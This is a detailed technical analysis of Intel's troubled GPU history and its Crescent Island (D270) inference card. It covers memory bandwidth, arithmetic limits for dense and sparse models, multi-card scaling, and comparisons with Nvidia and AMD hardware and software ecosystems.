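Late manufacturing, the usual explanation for Intel's troubles, accounts for only some of these products' problems. It fits Xeon Phi best, because Knights Hill depended on a manufacturing process that was not ready. It also explains part of Ponte Vecchio's delay, though Intel still had to assemble 47 pieces after moving the computing tiles to TSMC. It may have contributed to Arctic Sound's high cost. But Gaudi and Arc also struggled, and TSMC made both. Intel's factories were the best in the industry when it developed Larrabee, whose main weakness was its design.

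Software explains more of the failures in AI and graphics. Gelsinger blamed it for Gaudi's slow sales, and most AI developers already wrote for Nvidia's CUDA. Larrabee needed software for work that rival chips did in circuits, and Arc's early drivers ran games poorly that later ran much better on the same hardware. Xeon Phi fits this explanation poorly, since programmers could use standard x86 tools and large laboratories bought it. The i740 had compatibility problems, but better software could not have made the PC's main memory fast enough.

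Intel lost Rialto Bridge because its roadmaps kept changing. A customer who buys an accelerator spends months adapting software to it and wants to know that the next model will run the same programs. Intel's customers lost that assurance with Knights Hill, Nervana, Rialto Bridge and Falcon Shores. However, some of these changes resulted from earlier trouble. Intel canceled Larrabee's launch because the chip was already late, and a company would not necessarily do better by keeping every weak product on its roadmap.

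Good evidence shows that Intel teams competed in two cases, Larrabee and Nervana. A member of the Larrabee team, quoted by The Chip Letter, recalled that Intel's existing graphics engineers were "begging" to build a large conventional GPU while management backed Larrabee. Intel replaced Nervana when it bought a direct competitor. After 2020 Intel still had Gaudi and Xe, which needed different software, and this must have divided its programmers' time. The evidence that rivalry between teams ended Ponte Vecchio or Falcon Shores is weaker, since nobody involved has publicly said so.

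Another explanation, which Peddie offered in 2020, is that Intel was used to selling chips in enormous numbers, so a few million GPUs would never get much attention in its factories or from its finance chief. This fits well with the reported reasons for dropping Arctic Sound and the B770, since both chips worked but Intel apparently decided they would not be profitable. It does not explain what happened with Larrabee or Ponte Vecchio, because Intel spent heavily on both for years.

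## How does Intel's new data-center GPU work?

Crescent Island is a plug-in card that runs trained AI models. Intel gave it a large amount of cheap, fairly slow memory and enough arithmetic units to process long prompts quickly. It suits large models that use only a small part of their weights for each token, but it generates text slowly with models that use all of them. By October 2026 Intel had sent engineering samples to customers, but the card was not on general sale and had no public price.

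### From announcement to samples

Intel announced Crescent Island in October 2025 as a "power- and cost-optimized" GPU for inference in air-cooled company servers, according to CRN's *Intel Reveals 160-GB, Energy-Efficient Inference GPU As Part Of New Yearly Cadence*. The chip would have 160 GB of LPDDR5X memory and use a new architecture, Xe3P. Intel planned to send customers samples in the second half of 2026. Later that month, Intel (2025) told investors that the chip was for businesses and "token clouds," companies that run models for others and charge by the token.

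Intel released the other details gradually. At the Computex trade show in June 2026, it said the chip could use up to 480 GB of memory. In August, two of its engineers, Sumit Mohan and Hong Jiang, described the cores and caches at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design. Intel named the product line the Intel GPU D-series and gave its speed for the first time on October 12, at a summit of the Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data-center equipment. The first model is the D270.

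ServerNews' *Анонсирован Intel GPU D270, оптимизированный для инференса агентного ИИ* (2026) reported the next day that server makers, cloud providers and software developers were already receiving engineering samples, early units for testing the hardware and preparing their own products. Mass shipments had not begun. TechSpot's *Intel confirms Crescent Island GPU will pack 32 Xe3P cores* (2026) had reported that the official launch would be in 2027.

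Intel therefore kept to its schedule for samples, but that doesn't guarantee it will sell the chip. It also gave customers samples of Arctic Sound in 2020 and never sold it. Intel has since shown a little more of Crescent Island publicly. In November 2026 it published its own benchmarks of the D270 and demonstrated seismic modeling at SC26, a supercomputing conference.

### Inside the chip

Crescent Island is based on GPU designs but has little hardware specifically for graphics. TechSpot says it has none of the 3D or ray-tracing circuits in Intel's consumer graphics chips, while Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* says it lacks "most or all" of the units specific to graphics. It does have four video decoders and four encoders, which are useful for models that work with images and video.

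The chip has 32 Xe cores in four groups of eight. This is nominally the same number as in Intel's workstation card, the Arc Pro B70 (Killian, 2026, *Intel Benchmarks Show 350W GPU D270 Beating NVIDIA’s RTX PRO 6000*). Each core contains eight matrix engines, which multiply matrices, and eight vector engines, which do most other calculations, so the chip has 256 of each.

A model's weights sit in the LPDDR5X, outside the processor. When a core needs some of them, they pass through three smaller and faster stores on the chip:

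| Store | Size | Total on the chip | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache | 32 MB | 32 MB | all cores |
| L1 cache and local memory | 512 KB per core | 16 MB | one core |
| Registers | 1 MB per core | 32 MB | the engines in one core |

These caches total 80 MB, while a model with 70 billion weights takes up 70,000 MB in FP8. The chip can't keep the model in them from one token to the next, so it has to fetch nearly all the weights again at every step.

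The caches reduce reads from memory within a step. Several cores often need the same numbers because they are calculating neighboring tiles of one large result. The first request brings the numbers from the LPDDR5X memory into the L2 cache, where the other cores can read them. In *Crescent Island*, Mohan and Jiang (2026) call this cache a "bandwidth filter" that keeps the matrix engines supplied.

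The registers hold the numbers the engines are currently using. If a program needs more register space than is available, it has to move some numbers to slower memory and fetch them back later, which engineers call a spill. Xe3P has twice as much register space per core as Battlemage, the chip family in Intel's current Arc cards, and twice as much L1 cache. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Intel enlarged both to serve bigger matrix engines.

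After a matrix multiplication, the vector engines scale the results, add them to earlier ones and apply the nonlinear functions that a neural network needs between its layers. Xe3P directly supports two of these functions, sigmoid and tanh. The vector engines also handle 64-bit numbers at full rate, with each core doing 64 multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle, compared with eight in Intel's two previous designs. Language models rarely need such precision, but scientific and financial programs do.

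Programmers don't have to control all this by hand, because Intel's software connects the chip to PyTorch, the most common toolkit for building models, and to vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving them. Intel began testing this software on its Arc Pro cards in 2025, long before it had a Crescent Island chip. ServerNews reports that programs written for those cards will run on the D-series without a rewrite of their kernels, the small routines that run on the GPU itself. That could help Intel avoid some of the trouble it had with Gaudi, which used different software from its GPUs.

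### Systolic arrays

Each matrix engine is a systolic array, a grid of small arithmetic units that pass numbers directly to their neighbors on each tick of the chip's clock. The name comes from systole, the contraction of the heart that pumps blood.

Suppose an array has to multiply the row (1, 2) by the column (3, 4). The first unit calculates 1 × 3 and passes the result, 3, to the second. On the next tick, the second unit calculates 2 × 4, adds the 3 and gets 11. By then the first unit is working on another row. Once the array is full, every unit is busy on every tick, and no unit has to store its intermediate result in a register for the next one to read. This saves time, and it saves power because moving a number around a chip often takes more energy than multiplying it.

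The array's depth is the number of units in such a chain. Xe3P arrays are 16 deep, while those in its two predecessors, Xe2 and Xe3, were 4 deep. When a program multiplies two grids of 4,096 by 4,096, each entry in the result is the sum of 4,096 products. If each unit handles one product at a time, a 4-deep array can add only four products before it must save the running total, so it needs 1,024 rounds per entry, while a 16-deep array needs 256. In practice, each unit handles several small numbers at once, which reduces both figures by the same factor.

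A deeper array also does more arithmetic per tick, and Intel's published figures can be used to estimate how much. ServerNews gives the chip's peak speed for 64-bit numbers as 10.2 trillion calculations per second. The vector engines can do 4,096 of these calculations per tick (32 cores × 64 operations × 2, since each operation is a multiplication and an addition), which implies about 2.5 billion ticks per second. At that rate, 1.3 PFLOPS of FP8 requires each of the 256 matrix engines to do about 1,024 multiply-and-add operations per tick, or 64 at each of its 16 levels. A 4-deep array of the same width would do 256 per tick.

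The extra arithmetic is useful only if the engines have enough data. Mohan and Jiang compare Crescent Island with a Battlemage chip that has 20 cores and 18 MB of L2 cache. If its arrays are equally wide, Crescent Island can do about 6.4 times as much matrix arithmetic per tick, but its L2 cache is less than twice as large. Programs must therefore reuse each number more often after fetching it. A 16-deep array also takes longer to fill before producing its first result, which wastes time if only a few numbers follow. Long prompts and large batches keep such an array busy, but generating one token at a time for a single user does not.

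### Why Intel chose phone memory

LPDDR5X is slower than HBM, so Intel connected many LPDDR5X chips in parallel. Killian (2026) reports in *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast* that the connection between memory and processor is 1,280 bits wide. It carries 160 bytes per transfer, and about 9.4 billion transfers per second give the advertised 1.5 terabytes (TB) per second. A single stack of HBM4 is slightly faster than all this memory combined, but it holds less than a third of the card's 160 GB.

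Intel probably chose LPDDR5X mainly for cost and supply, given the shortage of HBM. When Intel announced the chip, Techzine's *Intel expands AI portfolio with Crescent Island GPU* called LPDDR5X a practical way to reduce costs and simplify production, though it might lower peak bandwidth. According to ServerNews, Intel considers memory capacity per watt and per dollar more important than peak bandwidth, even for services that spend most of their time on decode.

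LPDDR5X also needs little power for its capacity, which helps when the memory mainly holds data but not when the chip constantly reads all of it. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the older LPDDR5 uses less than a quarter as much power as an HBM4 stack of the same capacity. But the HBM4 stack moves about 11 times as much data per second, so it uses less than half as much energy for each gigabyte it moves.

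Phone memory also has to be more reliable in a data center, where thousands of chips run day and night and a single wrong bit can spoil a calculation without anyone noticing. Mohan and Jiang say that Crescent Island detects and corrects memory errors without reducing capacity or bandwidth. It also checks its memory regularly in the background and can stop using a damaged area while the rest keeps working.

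Intel's own card has 160 GB of memory. The 480 GB in many headlines is the maximum for cards that other manufacturers may build around the chip. Those manufacturers would presumably attach larger memory chips to the same connections, which would triple the capacity but leave the bandwidth at 1.5 TB per second. Reading the entire memory would then take 320 milliseconds instead of 107.

The complete card uses up to 350 watts, so eight would draw up to 2.8 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the server. Each card takes up two slots, and ordinary fans can cool it, so a company can install it without liquid cooling or special racks. HardverFokusz.hu's *Bemutatkozott az Intel Crescent Island GPU-ja* (2026) reports that there will also be liquid-cooled and dual-GPU versions.

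### How fast can it write?

The card's bandwidth and calculating speed set an upper limit on how fast it can generate text. Take a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, with 70 billion weights stored in FP8. The weights fill 70 GB. For one user, each new token takes at least

reading: 70 GB ÷ 1,500 GB per second = 46.7 milliseconds

calculating: 140 billion ÷ 1.3 million billion per second = 0.11 milliseconds

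The longer time sets the limit, so a single user gets at most about 21 tokens per second. That is faster than most people read, but an agent that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and code before it answers would need almost eight minutes. Storing the weights in FP4 would halve the reading time and double the limit to about 43 tokens per second. Real speeds will be lower in both cases, because no program uses the full bandwidth all the time.

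When the card processes a long prompt, it spends most of its time on arithmetic. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, it still reads the weights only about once, but it needs 1.4 million billion calculations, which take at least 1.1 seconds, over 20 times as long as reading the weights. Mohan and Jiang accordingly describe the chip as "prefill optimized." Agents create much of this kind of work because they keep feeding documents, search results and the output of other programs back into the model.

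The card's design strongly favors prefill, because it can do about 870 calculations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Each FP8 weight fills one byte and needs two calculations per token, so a step has to process about 430 tokens before the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Decode generates one token per user in each step, so it would need about 430 simultaneous users to reach that point.

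### Why 430 users are not enough

The figure of 430 leaves out the KV cache that each conversation needs. Each user added to a batch adds about 0.11 milliseconds of arithmetic, and in that time the card can read about 162 MB. Llama 3 70B needs roughly 164 KB of cache per token when it is stored in FP8, so a 1,000-token conversation needs about 164 MB, slightly more than the card can read in that time. With longer conversations, each new user adds more reading time than calculating time, so calculation never becomes the limit, no matter how many users there are.

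The caches also have to fit on the card. Intel's 160 GB version has 90 GB left after loading the model, enough for about 134 conversations of 4,000 tokens each. With that many running, each step takes 107 milliseconds because the card reads its entire memory. The matrix engines are busy for less than 15% of that time. Each user gets about nine tokens per second, and the card produces about 1,260 in total.

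A 480 GB card could hold about 610 of these conversations. It would still read only 1.5 TB per second, so each step would take 320 milliseconds and each user would get about three tokens per second, for a total of about 1,900. For a dense model and short conversations, tripling the memory would thus increase the card's output by only half and make every user wait three times as long for a reply.

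The extra memory is more useful when conversations are long and often pause. With a context of 128,000 tokens, the smaller card has room for four users and the larger one for 19. An agent may stop for several seconds or minutes while another program runs. During that time its cache uses memory but no bandwidth, so Intel's preference for capacity over bandwidth makes sense for this kind of work. If the card had to delete the cache to make room, it would need at least 14 seconds to process 128,000 tokens again.

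### Models that use part of their weights

Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their weights for each token. Most of these use a design called mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. All the experts must be in memory because the router might pick any of them for the next token, but the chip reads only the chosen ones.

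Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, has 80 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion per token. In each layer, the router picks 10 of 512 experts. In FP8 the model fills 80 GB, slightly more than the dense example, but the card reads only 3 GB per token. That takes 2 milliseconds, so the limit for one user rises from 21 tokens per second to 500.

Mohan and Jiang base much of their case for the chip on this change. They compare Llama 2 70B with Kimi K2, a sparse model with a trillion weights, and find that the newer model takes up 7.5 times as much memory but reads 4.4 times less data per token. These ratios seem to reflect a change in number format as well as in model design, since they fit if Llama 2 uses 16 bits per weight and Kimi K2 only 8. With the same format for both, the data read per token would fall by only a little more than half, while memory use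 would grow about 15 times. The trend toward needing more memory capacity is real either way, but smaller number formats account for part of the drop in reading.

The advantage also shrinks when many people use the model at once, because their tokens go to different experts. If the router spread tokens evenly and at random, 32 users would need almost half the experts in each layer of Qwen3-Next at every step, and 100 users would need about 86%. With 32 users, the card would read roughly 37 GB per step, so each user would get about 40 tokens per second, before counting their KV caches. That is nearly twice the dense model's limit but far below 500 tokens per second.

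Sparse models leave even more of the arithmetic units idle during decode. A large enough batch requires reading all 80 GB of weights, but the calculation for each user involves only 3 billion of them. The arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights only with about 11,600 simultaneous users, instead of 430.

Mohan and Jiang propose using the idle units for speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one step, much as it would process a short prompt. The large model keeps the guesses that match what it would have generated. In the published results they collected, sparse models with many experts accept between 2.9 and 4.9 tokens per check when the small model proposes eight. Doubling the number of guesses doubles the arithmetic but yields only 1.39 times as many tokens.

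For a dense model, this adds almost no time, since the card reads the same weights whether it checks one token or eight. With a sparse model, the eight guesses may need different experts. For a single user of Qwen3-Next, the card could then read up to about seven times as many expert weights to gain fewer than five tokens. The method should work better in large batches, which need most of the experts anyway. Mohan and Jiang's comparison leaves out tokens per second, so it does not show how much faster Crescent Island would become.

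### Does a 300-billion-parameter model fit?

Intel says that one D-series card supports models with up to 300 billion parameters (weights) and that eight cards support more than a trillion. It does not specify the number format or memory size behind either figure, though both greatly affect how large a model a card can support. The following table leaves out scaling factors and KV caches, and its speeds are upper limits for one user.

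| Model | Format | Weights | Left on a 160 GB card | Left on a 480 GB card | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 70 billion | FP8 | 70 GB | 90 GB | 410 GB | 21 |
| Qwen3-Next, 80 billion (3 billion active) | FP8 | 80 GB | 80 GB | 400 GB | 500 |
| Qwen3-235B (22 billion active) | FP4 | 118 GB | 42 GB | 362 GB | 136 |
| Dense, 300 billion | FP4 | 150 GB | 10 GB | 330 GB | 10 |
| Dense, 300 billion | FP8 | 300 GB | does not fit | 180 GB | 5 |

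The claim is true of Intel's own card only in FP4, and just barely. MXFP4, the standard version of FP4 that the chip supports, adds an 8-bit scaling factor to every 32 weights, which brings 300 billion weights to about 159 GB. Memory makers count a gigabyte as about 7% more than a billion bytes, so the card would have around 12 GB left, minus whatever the software needs. Llama 3.1 405B, a similar dense model, needs about a quarter of a megabyte of cache per token in FP8, so 12 GB is enough for about a dozen conversations of 4,000 tokens or a single one of 48,000.

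This conflicts with the chip's main purpose of serving many users with long conversations. A sparse model of around 235 billion parameters is a more realistic maximum for the 160 GB card, because it leaves room for the caches and still generates text quickly. A 300-billion-parameter model fits comfortably on a 480 GB card even in FP8, although a dense model of that size would generate only five tokens per second.

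The claim for eight cards is more plausible. Eight of Intel's own cards have 1,280 GB of memory in total. A trillion weights in FP8 would take up 1,000 GB, leaving 280 GB for the caches. The cards would also need links that let them work together.

### Linking several cards

Crescent Island cards exchange data over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection for plug-in cards in a computer. Each card has a fifth-generation link with 16 lanes, which carries about 64 GB per second in each direction. A PCIe switch can let several cards send data directly to one another. PCIe equipment is widely available and works with chips from any company, but each link has less than a twentieth of the bandwidth of the card's memory.

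Whether this is enough depends on how the operator divides the model. One method is to give each card a few consecutive layers, with each card passing its intermediate result to the next. For Llama 3 70B, this result is 8,192 numbers per token, or about 16 KB, which a PCIe link can carry in well under a millionth of a second, apart from a short delay before each transfer. But the cards have to work on each token one after another, so a single user's reply comes no faster than from one card. The operator needs several users at once to keep all the cards busy.

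The other method divides every matrix among all the cards. Eight cards can then read their shares of the 70 GB at the same time, which takes 5.8 milliseconds instead of 46.7 and raises the limit for one user to about 170 tokens per second. But the cards must combine their results twice in each of the model's 80 layers, which makes 160 times per token. These transfers are small during decode, so the delay before each one matters more than the bandwidth.

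During prefill, each card has to send a total of at least 26 GB for a prompt of 10,000 tokens, which takes about 0.4 seconds over PCIe. The arithmetic takes about 0.13 seconds when eight cards share it. The links would therefore slow down prefill, the phase for which Intel optimized the chip. Sending the intermediate results in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve the traffic, but the transfers would still take longer than the arithmetic. Operators with long prompts would probably do better to divide the model by layers or use a model small enough to fit on one card.

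## How does it compare with Nvidia's and AMD's chips?

Nvidia's Rubin and AMD's MI455X, the companies' leading AI chips, calculate and read memory 13 to 16 times as fast as Intel's D270. They each draw about 2,000 watts or more and come in liquid-cooled racks that cost millions of dollars. The D270's closest rivals are air-cooled cards for ordinary servers, such as AMD's MI350P. The D270 uses less power than the MI350P and has slightly more memory, but it is slower, so how well it competes depends largely on its price, which Intel had not announced by October 2026.

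### Sales

Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. That figure includes networking equipment and CPUs as well as GPUs. Vera Rubin, which combines Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026).

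AMD's data-center revenue in its third quarter was $8.5 billion, a company record, according to Kovar's *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (2026). Nvidia takes in that much in about a week. AMD's figure is about 7% of the two companies' combined data-center revenue, and it includes EPYC server CPUs, which sold very well, as well as GPUs.

AMD expects its share to grow. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that a $30 billion estimate for 2027 revenue from Instinct, AMD's line of AI GPUs, was "probably too low," according to DIGITIMES's *AMD says US$30 billion estimate for 2027 Instinct revenue*. At its October pace, Nvidia would earn $30 billion in less than a month.

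The D-series had not begun mass shipments by mid-October, so its share of this market was practically zero.

### Specifications

The table gives peak speeds and counts data moving in both directions on the links between chips.

| | Intel D270 | Nvidia Rubin | AMD MI455X | AMD MI350P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed | 1.3 PFLOPS | 17.5 PFLOPS | 20.1 PFLOPS | 2.3 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 160 GB LPDDR5X | 288 GB HBM4 | 432 GB HBM4 | 144 GB HBM3E |
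| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Power | 350 W | about 2,300 W | over 2,000 W | 600 W |
| Links between chips | 128 GB/s | 3,000 GB/s | 3,600 GB/s | 128 GB/s |
| Cooling | air | liquid | liquid | air |
| Price | not public | about $55,000 | about $28,000 | under $41,000 |

Rubin's speed and memory figures come from Nvidia. It had aimed for a memory bandwidth of 22 TB per second, but SemiAnalysis expected the first chips to be closer to 20 because memory makers were struggling to meet Nvidia's requirements. The power figure is from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, which says Nvidia raised the power from 1,800 watts to make the chip faster.

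AMD launched the MI455X in July 2026 and has published its speed and memory but not its power consumption. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* estimates that it uses more than 2,000 watts, because a rack of 72 uses more than 245 kilowatts and most of that goes to the GPUs. The MI350P figures are from AMD (2026), and customers can limit that card to 450 watts.

These prices are rough estimates. Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, estimates that Nvidia charges its largest customers $55,000 per Rubin GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent*. For AMD, Negi (2026) reports a March forecast of $7.2 billion in 2026 revenue from about 258,000 MI400-series chips, including the MI455X. That works out to about $28,000 per chip. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) estimates the price of a server with eight MI350P cards at $327,238, or about $41,000 per card, including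 a share of the rest of the server.

A chip can run well below its peak speed in use. StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI350P Enterprise PCIe AI Inference Returns to Standard Servers* lists a delivered FP8 speed of about 1.5 PFLOPS for the MI350P. That is two-thirds of its peak, because the card reaches its power and memory limits. Its delivered memory bandwidth, 3.6 TB per second, is much closer to the advertised figure. The D270 could fall short of its 1.3 PFLOPS peak by a similar proportion.

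### Performance per watt

Many data centers can't get as much electricity as they want, so their operators care about how much each watt achieves. Dividing the table's figures by power gives:

| Per watt | Intel D270 | Nvidia Rubin | AMD MI455X | AMD MI350P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed (TFLOPS) | 3.7 | 7.6 | at most 10 | 3.8 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4.3 | 8.3 | at most 12 | 6.7 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 0.46 | 0.13 | at most 0.22 | 0.24 |

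A TFLOPS is a thousandth of a PFLOPS. Speed per watt matters most for training and for processing long prompts, and the MI455X and Rubin are far ahead on it. They would still lead if the power used by the rest of their equipment were included. Helios, AMD's rack of 72 MI455X chips, does about 5.9 TFLOPS per watt at 245 kilowatts, including its CPUs and network, compared with 3.7 for the D270 card alone.

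Bandwidth per watt matters most when a model generates text, and the D270 has the lowest of the chips compared here. To serve one user with a dense 70-billion-parameter model in FP8, a chip has to read 70 GB for every token. At full power, this uses about 16 joules on the D270 and about 8 on Rubin.

The D270 leads only in memory capacity per watt. Its 160 GB version has nearly four times as much as Rubin, and a partner's 480 GB card would have 11 times as much if it also stayed within 350 watts. This helps with large sparse models that only a few dozen people use, or with long agent conversations that often pause.

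Mohan and Jiang describe Crescent Island as "designed for tokens/watt." The peak figures don't support this description for a busy service, because Rubin has about twice the speed and twice the bandwidth per watt. The description is more plausible for a lightly used service, since one D270 can hold a 235-billion-parameter model in FP4 and draws less than a sixth as much power as a Rubin GPU.

### Why the largest models run on racks

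Nvidia and AMD sell their fastest chips mainly as complete racks. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and AMD's Helios has 72 GPUs and 18 CPUs. AMD's previous generation linked only eight GPUs in this way, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X*. In a Helios rack, any GPU can send data to any other in a single hop. AMD says each GPU can also read and write all the others' memory, so programs can treat the rack's 31 TB of HBM as one pool.

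A sparse model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 GB in FP8. With a large enough batch of users, the system has to read all the weights at each step. Eight D270 cards have a combined bandwidth of 12 TB per second and need 83 milliseconds for this, which limits each user to 12 tokens per second. The NVL72 has a bandwidth of 1,400 TB per second and needs 0.7 milliseconds.

The GPUs also have to exchange intermediate results, usually twice in every layer. A model with 60 layers needs 120 exchanges per token, which would add 1.2 milliseconds if each took 10 microseconds. That would add little to the time per token on the eight D270 cards, but the NVL72 would spend more time on exchanges than on reading the weights. Faster memory therefore makes fast links more important. Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* describes one way Nvidia shortens the delays, which is to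 let a Rubin GPU detect, without involving the CPU, when data from another GPU has fully arrived.

The amount of data sent between GPUs matters too. Kimi K2, a model of this size that both Nvidia and AMD use to compare racks, routes each token to 8 of 384 experts in each of 60 layers. Those experts may be on eight different GPUs. The system sends each expert a copy of the token's intermediate result, which is 7,168 numbers long, and gets eight results back. If each number is sent in 8 bits and returned in 16, each token causes about 10 MB of traffic.

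With 10,000 users at once, each of the 72 GPUs would have to send about 1.4 GB at every step. Sending that much data would take about 1 millisecond over Nvidia's NVLink connections, which carry 1.5 TB per second in each direction, and 22 milliseconds over a PCIe link like the D270's.

Intel could not make up the difference by adding cards. Matching the NVL72's FP8 speed would take about 970 D270 cards, which would use around 340 kilowatts, not counting their servers. Matching the NVL72's HBM capacity would take only 130 cards.

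Most buyers of such racks are AI labs and cloud companies. Kovar reports that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online by early November. Anthropic plans to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of them, according to AMD. That would power about 8,000 racks if nothing else used the electricity. Companies buying at this scale can design whole buildings around liquid cooling.

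### Who might prefer a single card?

Most companies need far less. DataCenterNews Asia Pacific lists internal assistants, document search and customer service as typical uses for an air-cooled card, especially where a business cares about response time, running costs and where its data is stored. These companies often have servers with free PCIe slots. A rack would cost them about $7.8 million by Morgan Stanley's estimate, and would sit idle most of the time if only a few hundred people used it.

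Intel has competition in this market. AMD launched the MI350P in July 2026 for the same kind of server. The MI350P reads its memory 2.7 times as fast as the D270, so it could generate up to 57 tokens per second for one user of the dense 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 21 on the D270. It also processes prompts up to 1.8 times as fast. Neither card has dedicated links to other cards, so both depend on PCIe.

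Power is the D270's best argument against the MI350P. Suppose a server can supply 2,800 watts to its cards. It could run eight D270s or four MI350Ps:

| | Eight D270 | Four MI350P |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1,280 GB | 576 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 12 TB/s | 16 TB/s |
| FP8 speed | 10.4 PFLOPS | 9.2 PFLOPS |

Intel's cards would have more than twice as much memory and could do slightly more arithmetic, but AMD's would still have more memory bandwidth. Limiting each MI350P to 450 watts would make room for six, with a total of 864 GB of memory and up to 24 TB per second of bandwidth. The D270 would be better for a customer who wants to hold as many models and conversations in memory as possible, and the MI350P for one who wants fast replies from a dense model.

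### CUDA

Nvidia also has an advantage in software. Its CUDA platform consists of an extended version of the C++ programming language, a compiler that turns it into instructions for Nvidia's GPUs, and libraries of routines for common jobs such as multiplying matrices or passing data between GPUs. Programs written in CUDA run only on Nvidia's chips unless someone translates them. Nvidia supports CUDA on both gaming cards and data-center GPUs, so a student can learn it on a home PC and use the same skills at an AI lab.

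Most people who build AI models do not write CUDA themselves. They use PyTorch, which calls a kernel for each operation. Moving an ordinary PyTorch program to another company's GPU may require changing only a few lines. It is harder when the program relies on a kernel that nobody has written for the new chip, or one that runs slowly there.

For example, a fast kernel for attention, the part of a language model that reads the KV cache, cuts the work into tiles small enough to stay in the GPU's caches and registers. The best tile size depends on their size and on how the matrix engines read data. A kernel tuned for Nvidia's chips can give correct answers on a D270 but leave most of the chip's arithmetic units idle. Programmers then have to find new tile sizes or redesign the kernel, and many new models need their own kernels.

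A customer that switches also has to check that the model still gives good answers, because chips differ in how they round numbers. Its staff must learn new debugging tools. If a new model comes out with kernels only for CUDA, customers using other chips have to wait until someone rewrites the kernels for them.

These costs are largely fixed, so they matter less to big buyers. If switching took ten engineers half a year and cost $1.5 million, and each new card were $10,000 cheaper, a customer would break even at 150 cards. An AI lab buying 100,000 GPUs would save almost $1 billion, while a company buying 40 would lose over $1 million.

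This is awkward for Intel, which is aiming the D-series partly at companies that buy few cards. But a company that runs a popular open model with standard software probably has no kernels of its own to translate. Its costs depend on how much of the work Intel and volunteer programmers have already done.

AI may also make it easier to switch from CUDA. Anthropic and AMD are using the AI model Claude to tune programs for AMD's GPUs and speed up the development of ROCm, AMD's alternative to CUDA. AMD has also introduced tools that help coding agents write software for its chips. Intel could use the same methods, but so could every other competitor, and Nvidia could use them to improve CUDA.

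### Intel's software

Intel's alternative is oneAPI, a collection of compilers, libraries and tools for its CPUs and GPUs. Its main programming language is SYCL, an open standard based on C++. The Khronos Group, an industry body, maintains the standard, so other companies can write SYCL compilers for their own chips. Intel also offers a tool that translates CUDA programs into SYCL. Intel says the tool typically converts 90% to 95% of the code automatically. Programmers must translate the rest, which may include the hardest parts, and then tune the result.

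SYCL has found users in scientific computing, partly because Argonne's researchers needed it for Aurora. Few AI developers write it. Intel has therefore also added support for its GPUs to the software they already use, so that they need neither CUDA nor SYCL:

- PyTorch has run on Intel's Arc cards without a separate add-on since version 2.5, released in October 2024. A simple program needs little more than a different device name.
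- vLLM has a version for Intel GPUs.
- Triton, a language from OpenAI, lets programmers describe a kernel in terms of tiles, in a form similar to Python. A compiler then works out the details for each chip. Intel maintains the part that produces code for its own GPUs.

Triton could be especially useful to Intel because PyTorch can generate Triton kernels automatically. A developer may then get a reasonably fast kernel for an Intel GPU without knowing that the kernel exists. But the quality of these kernels depends on Intel's compiler, and the most heavily used ones often still need tuning by hand.

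None of this sets Intel apart from AMD, whose MI455X already supports PyTorch, vLLM, SGLang and Triton. AMD also has much larger customers to help it find problems, such as OpenAI, which is using Triton to tune its own models for the MI455X.

Intel promotes a common software foundation for its GPUs, and its early work on Arc Pro cards should help the D-series. But those cards lack some of the features that matter most in Crescent Island. Mohan and Jiang list the FP8 and FP4 formats for Crescent Island but not for Battlemage, the design used in the Arc Pro cards. Intel could test whether most of its software worked before it had a Crescent Island chip, but could not measure how fast the FP8 and FP4 kernels would run.

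### Tests on Intel GPUs

In MLPerf, a widely used set of AI benchmarks, companies run the same models under the same rules. For the inference round published in September 2025, Intel entered workstations with Xeon CPUs and 24 GB Arc Pro B60 cards. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, Intel calculated that the B60 delivered up to 1.25 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 and up to four times that of Nvidia's older L40S.

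The result showed that Intel's software could run a standard language model competitively for the price. But MLPerf measures speed, not price, so the comparison depends on the prices Intel chose. A model with 8 billion weights also fits on a single B60, so the result is weak evidence of how well Intel's cards run models that need several of them.

Intel published its own results for the D270 in November 2026. Killian reports that the D270 beat the RTX PRO 6000 by up to 5.9 times and concludes that it seems particularly well suited to scientific computing. The cards' speeds with 64-bit numbers help explain the gap. The RTX PRO 6000 handles these at only 1/64 of its 32-bit speed, or about 1.9 trillion calculations per second. The D270's peak is 10.2 trillion, more than five times as high.

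A similar lead in generating text is very unlikely. The RTX PRO 6000 has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 to 1.8 TB per second, depending on the version, which is slightly more than the D270's, so the two cards should generate text at about the same speed with a model that fits on both. The D270 could be much faster with a model that fits into its 160 GB but not into the Nvidia card's 96 GB.

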